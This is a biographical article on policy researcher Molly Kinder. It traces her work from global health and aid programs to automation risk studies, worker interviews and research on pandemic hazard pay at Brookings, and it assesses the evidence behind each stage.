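# Molly Kinder: her career and her research on work and technology

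## Education and international development work, 2001–2016

Molly Kinder is an American policy researcher who studies how technology changes work. She worked first on poverty in developing countries, then took up automation after moving to Georgetown University in 2016. Until June 2026 she was a senior fellow at Brookings Metro, which studies cities, regional economies and workers. It is a program of the Brookings Institution, a public policy think tank. The host of Brookings' podcast *The Current* (2025) introduced her by that title in December 2025. In June 2026, in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she announced that it was her last day in the job and that she was starting her own organization. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, a newsletter on workforce policy, reported her departure the same month. Some older profiles are out of date and still list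 her at Brookings, including *Molly Kinder* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and *Molly Kinder* from Equitable Growth, a research organization.

Her later research uses three terms. Automation potential is the share of a job's tasks that existing technology could do. A job with high automation potential may still survive because an employer may find the machine too expensive or customers may prefer a person. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) could make much faster. Kinder explained to Platformer that researchers rate tasks one by one and then add up the ratings for whole occupations. In an occupation with a high score, the software may help workers or replace them. Worker voice means workers having a say in how technology is introduced into their jobs. In Kinder's research, it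 also means using workers' own accounts as evidence.

None of this vocabulary appears in her first fifteen years of work. The fullest record of that period is her résumé, Brookings' *Molly Kinder*, which dates from her time at New America, another Washington think tank. Because the résumé is her own account, it matters where other sources agree with it and where they describe events differently.

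Kinder graduated from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in 2001 with a bachelor's degree in political science. She was the first woman in the Irish Guard of the university's marching band. She then worked with the Hispanic community in Portland, Oregon, as a Jesuit Volunteer, and researched the effects of American farm subsidies on developing countries for the charity Oxfam, according to the Center for Global Development's *The What Works Working Group*. In 2003 she joined the center, a Washington think tank that studies how rich countries' policies affect poor ones.

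### *Millions Saved*

The Center hired Kinder as a program assistant and put her on a project that ran from February 2003 to December 2004. Rajiv Shah, then at the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, had prompted it by asking, "So, what's worked?" The foundation funded the work, which was published in 2004 as the book *Millions Saved*. According to Northrup's review, *Critical Elements For Improved Global Health*, many people thought the health problems of poor countries could not be solved because of corruption, incompetence and lack of money, and doubted that foreign aid could do much about them, an opinion the book set out to counter.

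The Center convened fifteen experts as the What Works Working Group, chaired by the health economist Ruth Levine. One member was William Easterly, an economist known for criticizing foreign aid, whose participation makes the group's consensus somewhat more credible. The group first defined what would count as a success. It then invited more than 100 specialists, who were writing chapters for a separate reference work on disease control, to nominate cases. They submitted 60, according to the Center for Global Development, and the group kept 17.

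A program had to pass five tests, which Levine (2007), in *Case Studies in Global Health*, a revised edition of the book, sets out:

- It ran on a national, regional or global scale. The group excluded pilots and programs confined to a few districts.
- It addressed an important health problem, as measured in disability-adjusted life-years. One such unit is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.
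- It had a measurable effect on sickness or death. A rise in the number of children vaccinated did not count.
- It operated at full scale for at least five years in a row.
- It cost no more than about $100 for each of those life-years saved.

The third test was the hardest to apply, because health in most poor countries was improving anyway as incomes rose. Staff and members looked for peer-reviewed articles and official evaluations that could separate a program's effect from this trend, and the evidence they found varied considerably in strength. Mexico's Progresa program paid cash grants to poor rural families who took up health and education services. Mexico had designed the program's expansion to allow a randomized comparison between families inside and outside it. For Sri Lanka, the group relied on timing, since maternal deaths from hemorrhage fell as the health service introduced blood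 transfusion. The book's subtitle calls all of its cases "proven successes", though the evidence is stronger for Mexico than for Sri Lanka.

Tuberculosis killed 360,000 people in China in 1990. Antibiotics could cure it, but only if patients took them for at least six months, and many stopped once their cough went away. In 1991, with $58 million from the World Bank, the government began a ten-year project in 13 of its 31 mainland provinces. The project used DOTS, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. Clinics gave free diagnosis, and free drugs to the most infectious patients. Village doctors, who otherwise lived on patients' fees, received $1 for each patient they enrolled, $2 more for a laboratory check at two months and $4 when the patient finished the course.

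According to the Center for Global Development's *Controlling Tuberculosis in China*, the share of new patients cured rose from 52 to 95 percent. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of people with tuberculosis in the project areas fell by 36.1 percent. The best evidence that the project caused this decline comes from western China, where five provinces used DOTS and seven did not. Prevalence fell by 33.3 percent in the provinces that used DOTS and by 11.7 percent in the others. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2009) took this gap as evidence that DOTS produced a significant part of the decline. But the provinces were not randomly assigned, and the Center for Global Development says that social and economic differences between them may explain some of the gap.

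The project cost about $130 million. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated the cost of a year of healthy life at $15 to $20, a fifth or less of what the working group would accept. A Chinese study estimated a much higher cost per cure than the two agencies did ($537 for each new infectious patient, against less than $100 for a successful treatment), so the project's exact cost-effectiveness depends on which estimate is used. The larger shortfall was in finding the sick. By one estimate the project detected 53.5 percent of cases in 1998, against a target of 70 percent; the World Health Organization's figure for that year was 30 percent. The 95 percent cure rate therefore covers only patients whom the clinics found. The project prevented about 30,000 deaths a year, while planners had estimated 100,000 if it met all its goals.

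The group used the full set of cases to draw up a list of shared features, including political leadership, steady funding, good management and agreement among experts about the method. This is the weakest part of the book, because the group had no failed programs for comparison, and a failed program might have had all the same features. Levine concedes the point, explaining that failures are less well documented, and offers the list as a working checklist rather than a recipe.

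Kinder was a few years out of college when she worked on *Millions Saved*, and sources credit her differently. A summary of the book, Center for Global Development's *Millions Saved* (2004), gives the title credit to Levine and the working group "with Molly Kinder". A library catalog entry, Levine and Kinder's *Millions saved* (2004), lists her under "other authors", while the Center's suggested citation, Levine's *Millions Saved* (2005), omits her. Her résumé and her biography in the 2007 edition both call her a co-author. The most informative evidence is in that edition's acknowledgments, where Levine writes that Kinder gave "the better part of two years" to finding the cases, supporting the group and drafting several chapters. (Jane Seymour, not Kinder, wrote the first draft of the China chapter.) "Co-author" is fair for someone who drafted chapters, provided the reader knows that Levine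 led the work and the experts chose the cases.

Kinder says more than 60 university courses required the book, and the Center for Global Development reports that over 50 universities have used it with a companion teaching guide.

### Pakistan, Liberia and Harvard

Kinder left the Center in 2005 and, after consulting for the Gates Foundation, joined the World Bank in Islamabad. An earthquake had struck Pakistan that year, and she became junior task manager for a $400 million emergency recovery loan. She also collected and analyzed field data in rural India for the Bank, for a study of how people move out of poverty. In 2007 she worked in Monrovia as an intern and then special assistant to Liberia's finance minister, analyzing budget and fiscal policy and writing speeches and cabinet presentations. IAPP confirms the three countries and the two employers. Her work in Liberia led to a 2008 article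 in a Harvard journal, written with Emily Stanger, on women's place in the country's economic development. It is the earliest publication on her résumé about women's economic position, a subject she returned to when she studied automation.

By then she was finishing a master's degree in public administration in international development at Harvard's Kennedy School, which she received in June 2008. She was head teaching fellow for the economists Larry Summers and Lant Pritchett, and a research assistant to Rohini Pande, Sendhil Mullainathan and Abhijit Banerjee. In 2008 Kinder was also deputy chair of the poverty working group at the Clinton Global Initiative, a forum where companies and donors announced pledges. She says she led the creation of a $200 million pledge there on mobile banking for the poor. The pledge was separate from the fund of similar size that she helped to start five years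 later.

She returned to the Center for Global Development from 2008 to 2011 to manage a study group on American aid to Pakistan. Its members came from national security and foreign policy as well as development, and she presented its work to the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon, Congress and the government of Pakistan. She co-wrote the report *Beyond Bullets and Bombs: Fixing the U.S. Development Approach in Pakistan*. In 2010 she also co-wrote a book chapter with Nancy Birdsall, the Center's president, and Wren Elhai on how to spend billions well in Pakistan. By her count, the report drew more than 130 media mentions.

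### Two innovation funds

In 2011 Kinder joined the Obama administration as an appointee at USAID, then the American government's foreign aid agency. She worked at Development Innovation Ventures, a new fund inside the agency. After a year at another organization, she helped set up a second, larger fund, the Global Innovation Fund, based in London and Washington.

Both funds adapted to foreign aid the way venture capitalists finance young companies, which is in stages. A team qualifies for each larger grant by producing evidence from the previous stage. A small first grant pays for a pilot to find out whether an idea works at all and whether people will use it. A larger grant pays for a proper test of what the idea achieves and what it costs. The largest sums go to expanding the few ideas that have passed. In a hypothetical example, a fund gives ten teams $100,000 each, and two of the pilots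 succeed. It gives those two teams $1 million each for a full trial, and then $10 million to the one that succeeds in its trial. Of the $13 million spent, only $1.9 million went to the nine ideas that failed.

For *Millions Saved*, Levine's group looked back at programs that had already run at scale for five years, and it excluded pilots. A staged fund instead begins with pilots, before anyone can know which will succeed, so if it publishes its results it also builds the record of failures that the book lacked. But this method favors ideas whose effects appear quickly and can be counted. The public health services that benefited Sri Lanka's mothers over some sixty years would have been a poor fit for a series of short grants.

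As director of special programs at USAID, Kinder mainly raised and organized money. She created several special-purpose sub-funds and raised, in her words, "several millions of dollars" from the agency's country missions and Washington bureaus. RSA, a British charity whose American arm she has served as a trustee, accurately describes her as a director in a new innovation program, though she did not run the whole fund. In 2012, seven years before she began her research at Brookings, she contributed a chapter on the role of the private sector to a Brookings volume about innovation and global poverty.

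Kinder spent 2012 to 2013 in London at the ONE Campaign, an advocacy group that presses governments to act on extreme poverty. She directed policy across its offices in London, Paris, Brussels and Berlin and led its work on agriculture and nutrition, including its part in a G8 summit on nutrition. ONE then selected her for promotion to global policy director, responsible for a staff of 40. Her résumé has no separate dates for that post, and she moved to the Global Innovation Fund the same year.

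The fund started with more than $200 million. Its backers included the governments of the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden and Australia, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder. As vice president until 2016, Kinder handled the fund's relations with governments, foundations and development organizations. She also sat on its internal investment committee and was the executive responsible for several grants.

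Sources differ on whether she founded the fund. Brookings' copy of her résumé lists her as "Vice President | Co-Founder" in the heading of that entry, but the line below describes her as a "member of the founding team that designed, capitalized (>$200 million) and launched the fund". Craftsmanship Magazine's *Molly Kinder* calls her "co-founder and vice president", and IAPP credits her with co-founding a $200 million social impact fund. RSA calls her only "vice president". Short profiles like these usually draw on what their subject provides, so the two that call her a co-founder add little evidence beyond the résumé. "Member of the founding team" is the safer description because it fits everything else she reports about the job and does not suggest that she raised $200 million with only one or two partners.

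## Georgetown and New America: interviewing workers about automation, 2016–2019

In September 2016 Kinder moved to Georgetown University in Washington as professor of practice and director at the Beeck Center for Social Impact and Innovation. Much of the job resembled her earlier development work. She co-taught an undergraduate class on social innovation and managed a project with the city government to digitize students' health records. She also started an initiative on work, automation and skills, the earliest entry on that subject in her résumé. By January 2018 automation and work had become her main field, though she stayed involved in development through a Center for Global Development study group on technology and poor countries' prospects.

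That month she left her Beeck Center post but stayed on as a nonresident fellow. She also became an adjunct professor at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy. Her new seminar there, for graduate students, covered what AI means for society, the economy and public policy. Her résumé describes the seminar as "experiential", which suggests practical work as well as reading.

Other sources differ on these titles. At a May 2018 event, recorded in Brookings' *The Future of Work* (2018), the moderator still introduced her as the Beeck Center's director. IAPP links the AI course to her time as professor of practice, but her résumé and her 2018 author's note both place it under the adjunct post, which is probably correct.

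Also in January 2018, she joined New America as senior adviser to its Work, Workers, and Technology initiative. Kristin Sharp ran the initiative and Kinder directed its research, so the title "director of research" in a later Brookings biography fairly describes the job. By her own account, she raised $1.25 million for the work.

### Automation potential in Phoenix and Indianapolis

New America was starting a series of one-day workshops called ShiftLabs, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Each brought together mayors, employers, educators and others to plan for automation in their region. More than 40 people came to the first, in Phoenix in April 2018, and 55 to the second, in Indianapolis in May. Kinder estimated how many local jobs were at risk in each city.

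Kinder explains the method in *Automation Potential for Jobs in Indianapolis* (2018). She began with scores for about 700 occupations, taken from the data company Burning Glass Technologies and largely from a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Each score is the likelihood that computers could do an occupation's tasks with existing technology. Cashiers, for example, scored 97 percent. This measure differs slightly from the usual meaning of "automation potential", which is a share of tasks. Kinder then classed occupations as high risk (85 percent or more), medium (50 to 85) or low (below 50).

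Next she took government figures for the number of people in each occupation in the metropolitan area. Indianapolis had 22,760 cashiers, who earned $19,670 a year on average. Because cashiers belong to the high band, all 22,760 count as high-risk jobs, rather than 97 percent of them. The occupations in that band had 337,900 jobs in total, or 35 percent of the region's roughly 965,000 jobs. Cashiers alone made up a little over two percentage points of that share.

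The result depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. The largest occupation in Indianapolis, moving freight and stock by hand, employed 34,190 people and scored exactly 85 percent. Kinder's table lists it as medium risk, although her definition of high risk starts at 85. If the total follows the table, counting this occupation as high risk would add about three and a half percentage points to the city's high-risk share. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia used the same Oxford data with a cut-off of 95 percent, and the highest share it found in any metropolitan area was 21.6 percent, in Altoona, Pennsylvania.

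A weighted average avoids the problem because an occupation on the border between two bands makes no sudden difference to the result. In Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, researchers at Tufts University multiply each occupation's exposure score by the number of people in it, add up the results and divide by the total workforce. In Abilene, Texas, 50 chief executives with a score of 0.63 contribute 31.5 to the city's total of 31,890.5, which is divided by 63,940 workers to give an average of 0.50. The choice of measure also affects the result. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), at Brookings, counted the jobs in which existing technology could do more than 70 percent of the tasks, and arrived at a quarter of American jobs.

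Phoenix had 649,040 high-risk jobs, also 35 percent of its total and the same share as in the country as a whole. The shares were likely to be similar because each occupation gets the same score everywhere, and only the mix of occupations varies by city. The details on occupations and pay were more useful to local leaders than the total. Compared with the nation, Phoenix had fewer factory workers and more office and sales staff, according to AZ Big Media, a local business publisher, while Indianapolis had proportionally 46 percent more people in transport and moving goods. In Indianapolis, high-risk jobs paid $31,085 on average and low-risk ones $66,803.

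Kinder warned that a high score does not mean that a job will disappear. For example, Kroger installed the first self-checkout machines in Atlanta in 1986 (Harknett, 2024), yet cashier was still the third most common occupation in the United States in 2019. Some press coverage dropped the warning. Axios' *The coming jobs apocalypse* (2018) presented the Indianapolis figure as 338,000 people "at high risk of automation taking their jobs". AZ Big Media added a date, 2030, to the Phoenix estimate, although the scores describe existing technology and contain no date. Kinder may have encouraged that reading, since she told the Brookings audience in May that the workshops used data on how occupations would change "by, say, 2030".

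The workshops had modest practical results. *Automation Nation* (Garcia, Kinder and colleagues, 2019) reports that Phoenix's workforce board began to look into funding to retrain retail workers after seeing the figures. In Indianapolis, New America took up three projects with participants, including training tools for tradespeople. But it also found that local leaders were most interested in attracting technology jobs and gave far less attention to the low-paid workers identified in the figures.

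### Women and automation

The city studies also pointed to a group that Kinder thought most people had missed, older women in "back-office functions" such as payroll and human resources. She raised this concern at Brookings in May 2018 and developed it the following February in New America's *The Future of Work for Women* (2019). News stories about automation mostly showed male factory workers and truck drivers, but about 9 million Americans worked in production jobs, while nearly 22 million, most of them women, worked in office and administrative jobs. Using the same Oxford scores and 85 percent cut-off, she calculated that women made up 54 percent of workers in high-risk occupations nationally, although they were less than half of the labor force. The figure was 58 percent in Phoenix and 55 percent in Indianapolis.

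Because nobody had counted the women in each city's occupations, Kinder applied national proportions. Women held 73 percent of cashier jobs across the country, for example, so she assumed that they held about 16,600 of the 22,760 in Indianapolis. The gap between men and women also depends on the cut-off for high-risk work. When she included workers who move freight and stock by hand, women's share of high-risk work in Indianapolis fell from 55 to 51 percent. Her figures are good evidence that automation is not mainly a threat to men, but weaker evidence that women face a much greater risk.

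The rest of the paper is about what jobs displaced women might move into. Women held only 19 percent of software developer jobs, so growth in technology would do little for most of them. They were also scarce in management, which is harder to automate than the work managers oversee. Care work seemed more likely to provide jobs, since the government expected the number of home health aide jobs to grow by 47 percent by 2026, but these jobs paid very poorly and offered little security.

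Education complicates the picture. Clerical jobs had been shrinking since the 1980s, and women as a group had coped better than men who lost factory work. The share of women in the labor force with a college degree rose from 11 percent in 1970 to 40 percent in 2016, and many moved up into professional jobs while men more often moved down into low-paid services. An occupation can therefore shrink without leaving the group that filled it worse off, although that is little comfort to a payroll clerk in mid-career who has no degree. (Clerical workers became central to her later research on generative AI, and she told Work Shift, a news site about jobs and education, that the risk to such women still got too little attention.)

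Kinder mostly recommended further research. She wanted more women among the experts who discuss automation, and she listed questions for New America to work on, such as how to improve care jobs. Her most concrete proposal was to interview workers, which New America was already doing.

### *Worker Voices*

Four McCourt students had made a first attempt at such interviews in the summer of 2018, on fellowships that Kinder created and found the money for. They used human-centered design, a product development method in which designers start by talking at length to the people they hope to serve. Abanin, González-Alarcón and colleagues (2018), in *Local Perspectives from Workers on Automation and the Future of Work*, describe two weeks of visits to malls, offices, hospitals and transport hubs around Washington. They picked occupations that employed many people and were vulnerable to automation,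 and interviewed 13 workers for 45 minutes to an hour each. Nine were men and five were drivers.

Almost all of the workers were anxious about the future, but they worried about retirement or providing for their children, and rarely about automation. Most liked the technology they already used at work. Nobody brought up training unprompted, which surprised the students, because experts on the future of work tended to assume that retraining was the answer. Several had ideas for small businesses but neither the time nor the savings to try them.

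Over the next year, Kinder led the main study with Amanda Lenhart, deputy director of the Better Life Lab, New America's program on work, family and gender. They conducted 40 in-depth interviews in four regions of the country. The team chose people by occupation, looking for a varied mix of office staff, fast-food employees, cashiers and others who worked in grocery and retail stores. Women made up most of the group, and more than half of the interviewees were Black or Latino, according to *Putting the worker in the future of work*, a Brookings article Kinder wrote shortly before the report came out.

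Self-checkout drew the strongest complaints. In Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, Kinder quotes at length retail workers whose main complaint was about hours. One cashier, whose store had eight of the machines, said managers used them to "cut our hours, cut our manpower". Many retail workers were already short of the hours they needed to pay their bills and qualify for benefits such as health insurance. A cashier whose shifts are cut may lose both income and insurance without losing the job, which the city studies could not have picked up because they counted jobs.

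Other workers did see or expect fewer jobs. In Axios' *What the future of work looks like today* (2019), a 29-year-old fast-food worker recalled that "computers and one cashier" had replaced three cashiers. Naomi, who managed an apartment complex, thought that new personnel software would let one person do the work and that her employer "could get rid of me". Kinder and Lenhart concluded in *Worker Voices* (2019) that new technology can "exacerbate financial insecurity" when employers hold down wages or hours, or let people go.

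Workers also doubted that self-checkout was much of an improvement. They told the interviewers that the machines broke down, made theft easier and shifted the cashier's work to customers, who resented it. Kinder connected this to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which displace workers while raising productivity only a little. The workers saw such machines as a choice companies had made to save money, without asking the staff, rather than as something inevitable. Cordelia Cooper, a grocery cashier for 41 years, said at the report's launch that her store's new system was physically painful to use and that nobody had asked the cashiers how it was working.

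The interviews suggest that workers were held back from retraining more by a lack of money and time than by a lack of interest. Slackfeed's *Worker Voices* (2020), a blog repost of a summary of the report, describes people who wanted new skills and credentials but had trouble getting them. Low pay made it hard for them to prepare for another career, and women often had care and household duties as well. This is consistent with the 2018 pilot, in which people didn't talk about training. They were busy with bills and children, and few had concrete plans to change occupation.

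The two sets of interviews differ more on technology. The pilot's interviewees were generally positive about it, while many of those in *Worker Voices* were angry. The most likely reason is that they held different jobs. The pilot included five drivers and only one cashier, while the later team sought out workers in stores, fast food and offices. Interviews with forty people chosen this way cannot show what share of American cashiers dislike self-checkout. They also cannot establish that the machines caused the cuts in hours, because a store might also cut shifts when sales fall or customers move online. Separating these causes would require schedules from stores with and without the machines. The interviews are better suited to finding out how a change affects people and to catching problems that a survey might not ask about, like the link between shifts and insurance. A larger sample is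 better for measuring how common a view is, and the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group, had surveyed 1,100 retail workers earlier that year for *Technology and Disruption* (2019).

Kinder and Lenhart urged policymakers to design programs around workers' whole circumstances, including their pay and family duties, and to serve a more diverse group of workers. In her two Brookings articles, Kinder went further and called for stronger labor laws, a better safety net and a say for workers in how employers introduce technology. To support the last point, she cited the health care company Kaiser Permanente. When it brought in new information technology in the early 2000s, its unions took part in the decisions and won job and wage protections and guaranteed training. Clinical results also improved. The workers' gains depended on unions, however, and Kinder acknowledges that many of the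 workers in the occupations she studied had no union.

New America published *Worker Voices* on November 21, 2019. Kinder had done the research at New America but had since joined Brookings, and her article announcing the release calls her a new David M. Rubenstein Fellow there. In January 2020, *Molly Kinder on worker perspectives and the future of work*, a podcast from The Conference Board, a business group, introduced her as both a Brookings fellow and the report's lead author. New America's California office, New America CA, also interviewed workers in Fresno for a local economic plan. Kinder continued to use the interview method at Brookings, where she was soon interviewing frontline workers during the pandemic.

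## Brookings Metro: research on essential workers' pay from 2019

On July 11, 2019, Brookings named Kinder one of ten new David M. Rubenstein Fellows. Rubenstein, a Brookings trustee and co-founder of the investment firm Carlyle Group, funded the fellowship, which gave early- and mid-career scholars two years in one of the institution's research programs. Brookings (2019) described her subject as the effect of new technology on low-wage workers and women. The fellows were due to start that fall, and The Org, a business directory, dates her arrival to October 2019. That date fits the title she was using when *Worker Voices* came out in November. She joined the Metropolitan Policy Program, later renamed Brookings Metro, and stayed on after the fellowship's two years. In December 2021, Brookings (2021) listed her simply as a fellow there.

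About five months after she arrived, the pandemic changed her subject.

### Interviews with essential workers

In March 2020, as shoppers stocked up for lockdown, Kinder spent a week visiting supermarkets around Washington and interviewing their workers. Her Brookings article, *Grocery workers are keeping Americans alive during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describes packed stores with few visible safeguards. Michelle Lee, a Safeway cashier in Virginia, said she and her colleagues each served 200 customers a day from about two feet away. Most of the workers were more afraid for relatives at home and elderly customers than for themselves. In her later research on generative AI, Kinder contrasted essential workers like these, who had to do their jobs in person during the pandemic, with people who could work from home.

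By November she had done dozens of interviews, with poultry plant workers, home health aides, nurses and mail carriers as well as store staff. Brookings published some of them as profiles of named workers, with facts about pay in their occupations. One profile was of Yvette Beatty, a 60-year-old home health aide in Philadelphia, who supported a family of seven on $11 or $12 an hour after about 35 years in the field. Kinder also interviewed the same people again to follow how their views changed. Jeffrey Reid, a meat clerk at a Giant supermarket, was grateful for a 10 percent raise in the spring. After the company withdrew it, he told her that grocery workers had gone "from being essential to being sacrificial".

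Reid spoke at a Brookings event that November with Lisa Harris, a Kroger cashier, and Sabrina Hopps, a housekeeping supervisor at an acute care facility. All three agreed to join Brookings' first worker advisory board. Kinder explained at the event, recorded in Brookings' *Beyond giving thanks* (2020), that other workers had equally powerful stories but lacked the union protection to tell them under their own names. The best-known workers in her research were therefore largely union members. Reid and Harris were both shop stewards, who represent their coworkers to management and probably have firmer views on pay than most workers.

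*The Hazards of Hazard Pay*, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a related complaint, dismissing the interviews as anecdotes from employees who, unsurprisingly, wanted more money. The interviews are indeed a weak measure of opinion. They were mainly useful for choosing what to study, because workers brought up wages and hazard pay (extra money for dangerous work) more than any other issue. The interviews also showed why many workers preferred an hourly raise to a bonus, which was less predictable and did not grow with each additional hour of risk.

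In *COVID-19's essential workers deserve hazard pay*, published by Brookings in April 2020, Kinder compared the main proposals. Her minimum was a living wage, enough to cover basic expenses, which she put at $16.14 an hour. A grocery cashier on the median wage of $10.93 would earn $12.93 with the $2 raise several chains were offering, and $13.66 with the 25 percent supplement in federal pay rules. Time and a half would bring the cashier to $16.40, just above Kinder's minimum. Double pay would go well above it but would be expensive for well-paid staff. She suggested paying everyone below an income ceiling the same flat amount, which would help low earners most. Senate Democrats had proposed a similar flat raise of about $13 an hour, which would nearly double a low wage but add less than 15 percent to a surgeon's.

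Kinder repeated the call that autumn in Brookings' *The COVID-19 hazard continues, but the hazard pay does not*. Congress never passed a dedicated fund, so whether essential workers got extra pay depended mostly on their employers.

### *Windfall Profits and Deadly Risks*

Kinder's next report, Brookings' *Windfall profits and deadly risks* (2020), examined what the largest employers could afford. She wrote it with Laura Stateler, a research assistant, and Julia Du, an intern. They studied 13 of the 20 biggest retailers in America: Ahold Delhaize (Giant's owner), Albertsons, Amazon, Best Buy, Costco, CVS Health, Dollar General, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, Target, Walgreens and Walmart. Together these companies employed more than six million people.

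Kinder and her coauthors calculated the pay increase at each company by adding up the temporary raises, bonuses and permanent increases for someone working 40 hours a week, then averaging the total over the hours from mid-March to mid-November. They compared profits for the year to date in 2020 with those for the same period of 2019. Combined profits had risen by $16.7 billion, or 40 percent, while pay had risen by an average of $1.11 an hour, or 10 percent. The temporary raises had lasted 79 days on average, and most had ended by June.

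Kroger stopped paying its $2 hourly raise after less than two months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hazard pay for grocery workers gets a big boost from L.A* (2021), so the raise was worth at most about $640 to a full-time worker. Kroger also paid bonuses, including $300 in March. The raise and bonuses together averaged 87 cents an hour over the eight months, or roughly $1,250 for a full-time worker. Kroger's profit rose by 90 percent to $2 billion over the first two quarters of the year. (The 87 cents and the profit figure are both from Nieves (2021), *A California city raised essential worker pay*, a Politico article that draws on the Brookings report.) Kroger returned $211 million to shareholders by buying back shares in the second quarter, and in September it announced a further $1 billion of buybacks.

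Best Buy, Target and Home Depot paid their frontline workers an average of $2.53 an hour extra, while CVS paid 21 cents extra.

The headline comparison of 40 percent with 10 percent is of limited use because the first is a percentage of profit and the second a percentage of wages, which are very different sums. Comparing dollar amounts is more informative, and the authors could do this for the six companies that disclosed the cost of their extra pay. On average, these companies spent less than half as much on extra pay as they gained in additional profit. Amazon and Walmart could have quadrupled their hazard pay and still earned more than the year before. Home Depot was the exception, spending more on extra pay than it gained in profit.

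The study also left out seven of the top 20 companies, either because they published no accounts or because they were in struggling lines such as clothing and had paid nothing extra. Its results therefore describe the more successful retailers, and two of those, Amazon and Walmart, earned nearly two-thirds of the additional profit. An Amazon spokesperson called the study "flawed", according to The Daily World's *Food retailers see 'eye-popping profits' as workers reap little benefit*. Costco's position is unclear. The November report says that none of the 13 companies was still giving hazard pay, apart from those that had made permanent raises, but two months later Kinder wrote that Costco would sustain its $2 an hour through March.

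### Citations in city laws

In January 2021 the city council of Long Beach, California, voted to make large grocery chains pay workers an extra $4 an hour for at least 120 days. Kinder wrote in Brookings' *Local COVID-19 hazard pay mandates* that council members had cited her research when they introduced the measure, as had officials in Seattle and Los Angeles County.

Seattle's law confirms her account for that city. The Seattle City Council passed *Ordinance 126274* (2021) by 8 votes to 0 on January 25, requiring grocery businesses with more than 500 employees worldwide to pay workers $4 an hour in hazard pay. The preamble cites the Brookings program on retailers' record profits, and a later finding repeats the $16.7 billion, 40 percent and 10 percent figures. The City of Los Angeles required $5 an hour for 120 days in *Premium Hazard Pay for On-Site Grocery and Drug Retail Workers* (2021),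 which cites the November analysis in its opening section. A premium pay ordinance from the City of Albany, California, and a proposal that the City of Berkeley (2021) put to its council also cite it.

Kinder and her co-authors wrote that the companies earned "on average an extra $16.7 billion", although that was the total for all 13, or about $1.3 billion each. The drafters in Seattle and Los Angeles even copied the mistaken words "on average".

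Her IAPP biography goes further, claiming that "dozens" of city and county mandates cited her research. Nieves counted 37 California cities and counties that followed Long Beach in passing mandates. Dozens of citations are plausible because cities borrowed from one another's laws, but Nieves's count does not establish how many laws cited her. Nieves offers better evidence of her wider influence, reporting that businesses, union leaders and labor economists all traced the push for mandates to the Brookings report. Kinder shared the credit with the United Food and Commercial Workers, the grocery workers' union, which organized the campaign. In a statement, the union used her January analysis to press Congress and chief executives for hazard pay.

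The biography also says that her research influenced federal policy and state programs, but the evidence for this is thinner. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio praised her work in his keynote at the November event, but he had asked President Trump for pandemic premium pay in March, before her April report. A year after that report, Kinder wrote in Brookings' *With federal aid on the way* that "little progress has been made" on hazard pay, and urged state and local governments to act.

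### The dispute over mandates

Grocers argued that they could not absorb such raises. According to *Consumer and Community Impacts of Hazard Pay Mandates*, a study of the California proposals, average profit margins in the industry were 1.4 percent in 2019 and rose temporarily to 2.2 percent in 2020. Grocery workers in the state earned about $18 an hour, so an extra $5 would raise a store's labor costs by 28 percent. The California Grocers Association sued several cities, including Long Beach.

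Kroger closed five stores in Long Beach and Los Angeles after those cities passed hazard pay mandates. It described the stores as underperforming. In a letter to Long Beach workers, which an employee read aloud for PBS's *An unexpected pitfall for some cities' mandatory hazard pay for essential workers*, Kroger partly blamed the cost of the ordinance. Andrea Zinder, president of the union's local branch, called the closures retaliation, and the union pointed out that most grocery stores had stayed open.

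Kinder replied that the big chains had the money. In her January article, she showed that Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons had together earned an extra $6.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2020, while their hazard pay averaged 76 cents an hour through the end of the year. Albertsons had spent nearly $1.9 billion on buybacks and about $350 million on hazard pay and expanded sick pay. The grocers' own numbers support part of her case, since margins rose by more than half, from 1.4 to 2.2 percent.

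But a chain can earn billions and still close a weak store when that store's wage bill jumps. Paying all of Kroger's roughly 453,000 workers an extra $4 an hour for 120 days would have cost about $1.2 billion if they had all been full-time. That is more than the company's additional profit in the first half of 2020, though well below its total profit, and the mandates covered only a small part of the country. The data strongly suggest that Kroger could afford the raises in the cities that required them. They don't show whether it closed the five stores because of the cost, to warn other cities, or because it would have closed them anyway.

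The results for workers were mostly good but uneven. Tony Campanello, a Long Beach supermarket worker of nearly 44 years, told Nieves that the money helped him save and pay the first and last month's rent on a new apartment. Jackie Lopez, a part-time clerk in Los Angeles County, caught up on bills after she and her husband had missed two weeks' work with COVID-19. Her store also cut some employees' hours, including hers for about three weeks.

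The mandates covered fewer workers than the federal program Kinder wanted. They left out janitors, home health aides and nursing home staff, whose employers had mostly not profited from the pandemic. She told PBS that many of those employers had struggled, so she had asked Congress for the money. Most of the local laws were also temporary. A court dismissed a lawsuit against Seattle's law in March 2021 (City of Seattle, 2021), but the council repealed the law the following year by 5 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *Seattle ends COVID hazard pay for grocery store workers*.

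### The 2022 follow-up

In April 2022, Kinder wrote about company profits again, with Stateler and Katie Bach, a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings who was also an executive at the restaurant chain &pizza. Their Brookings report, *Profits and the pandemic*, covers 22 companies with more than seven million frontline workers, from January 2020 to October 2021. The sample was no longer limited to businesses that had done well, and included hotel and entertainment companies such as Hilton and Disney. The hardest-hit companies furloughed more than 380,000 workers and laid off more than 40,000. Nearly half of those companies also changed their pay rules in ways that protected their chief executives' compensation.

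Most of the 22 companies had raised wages, but after inflation the average gain was only 2 to 5 percent. No more than seven paid at least half their workers a living wage. The authors now put that wage at a national average of $17.70 an hour.

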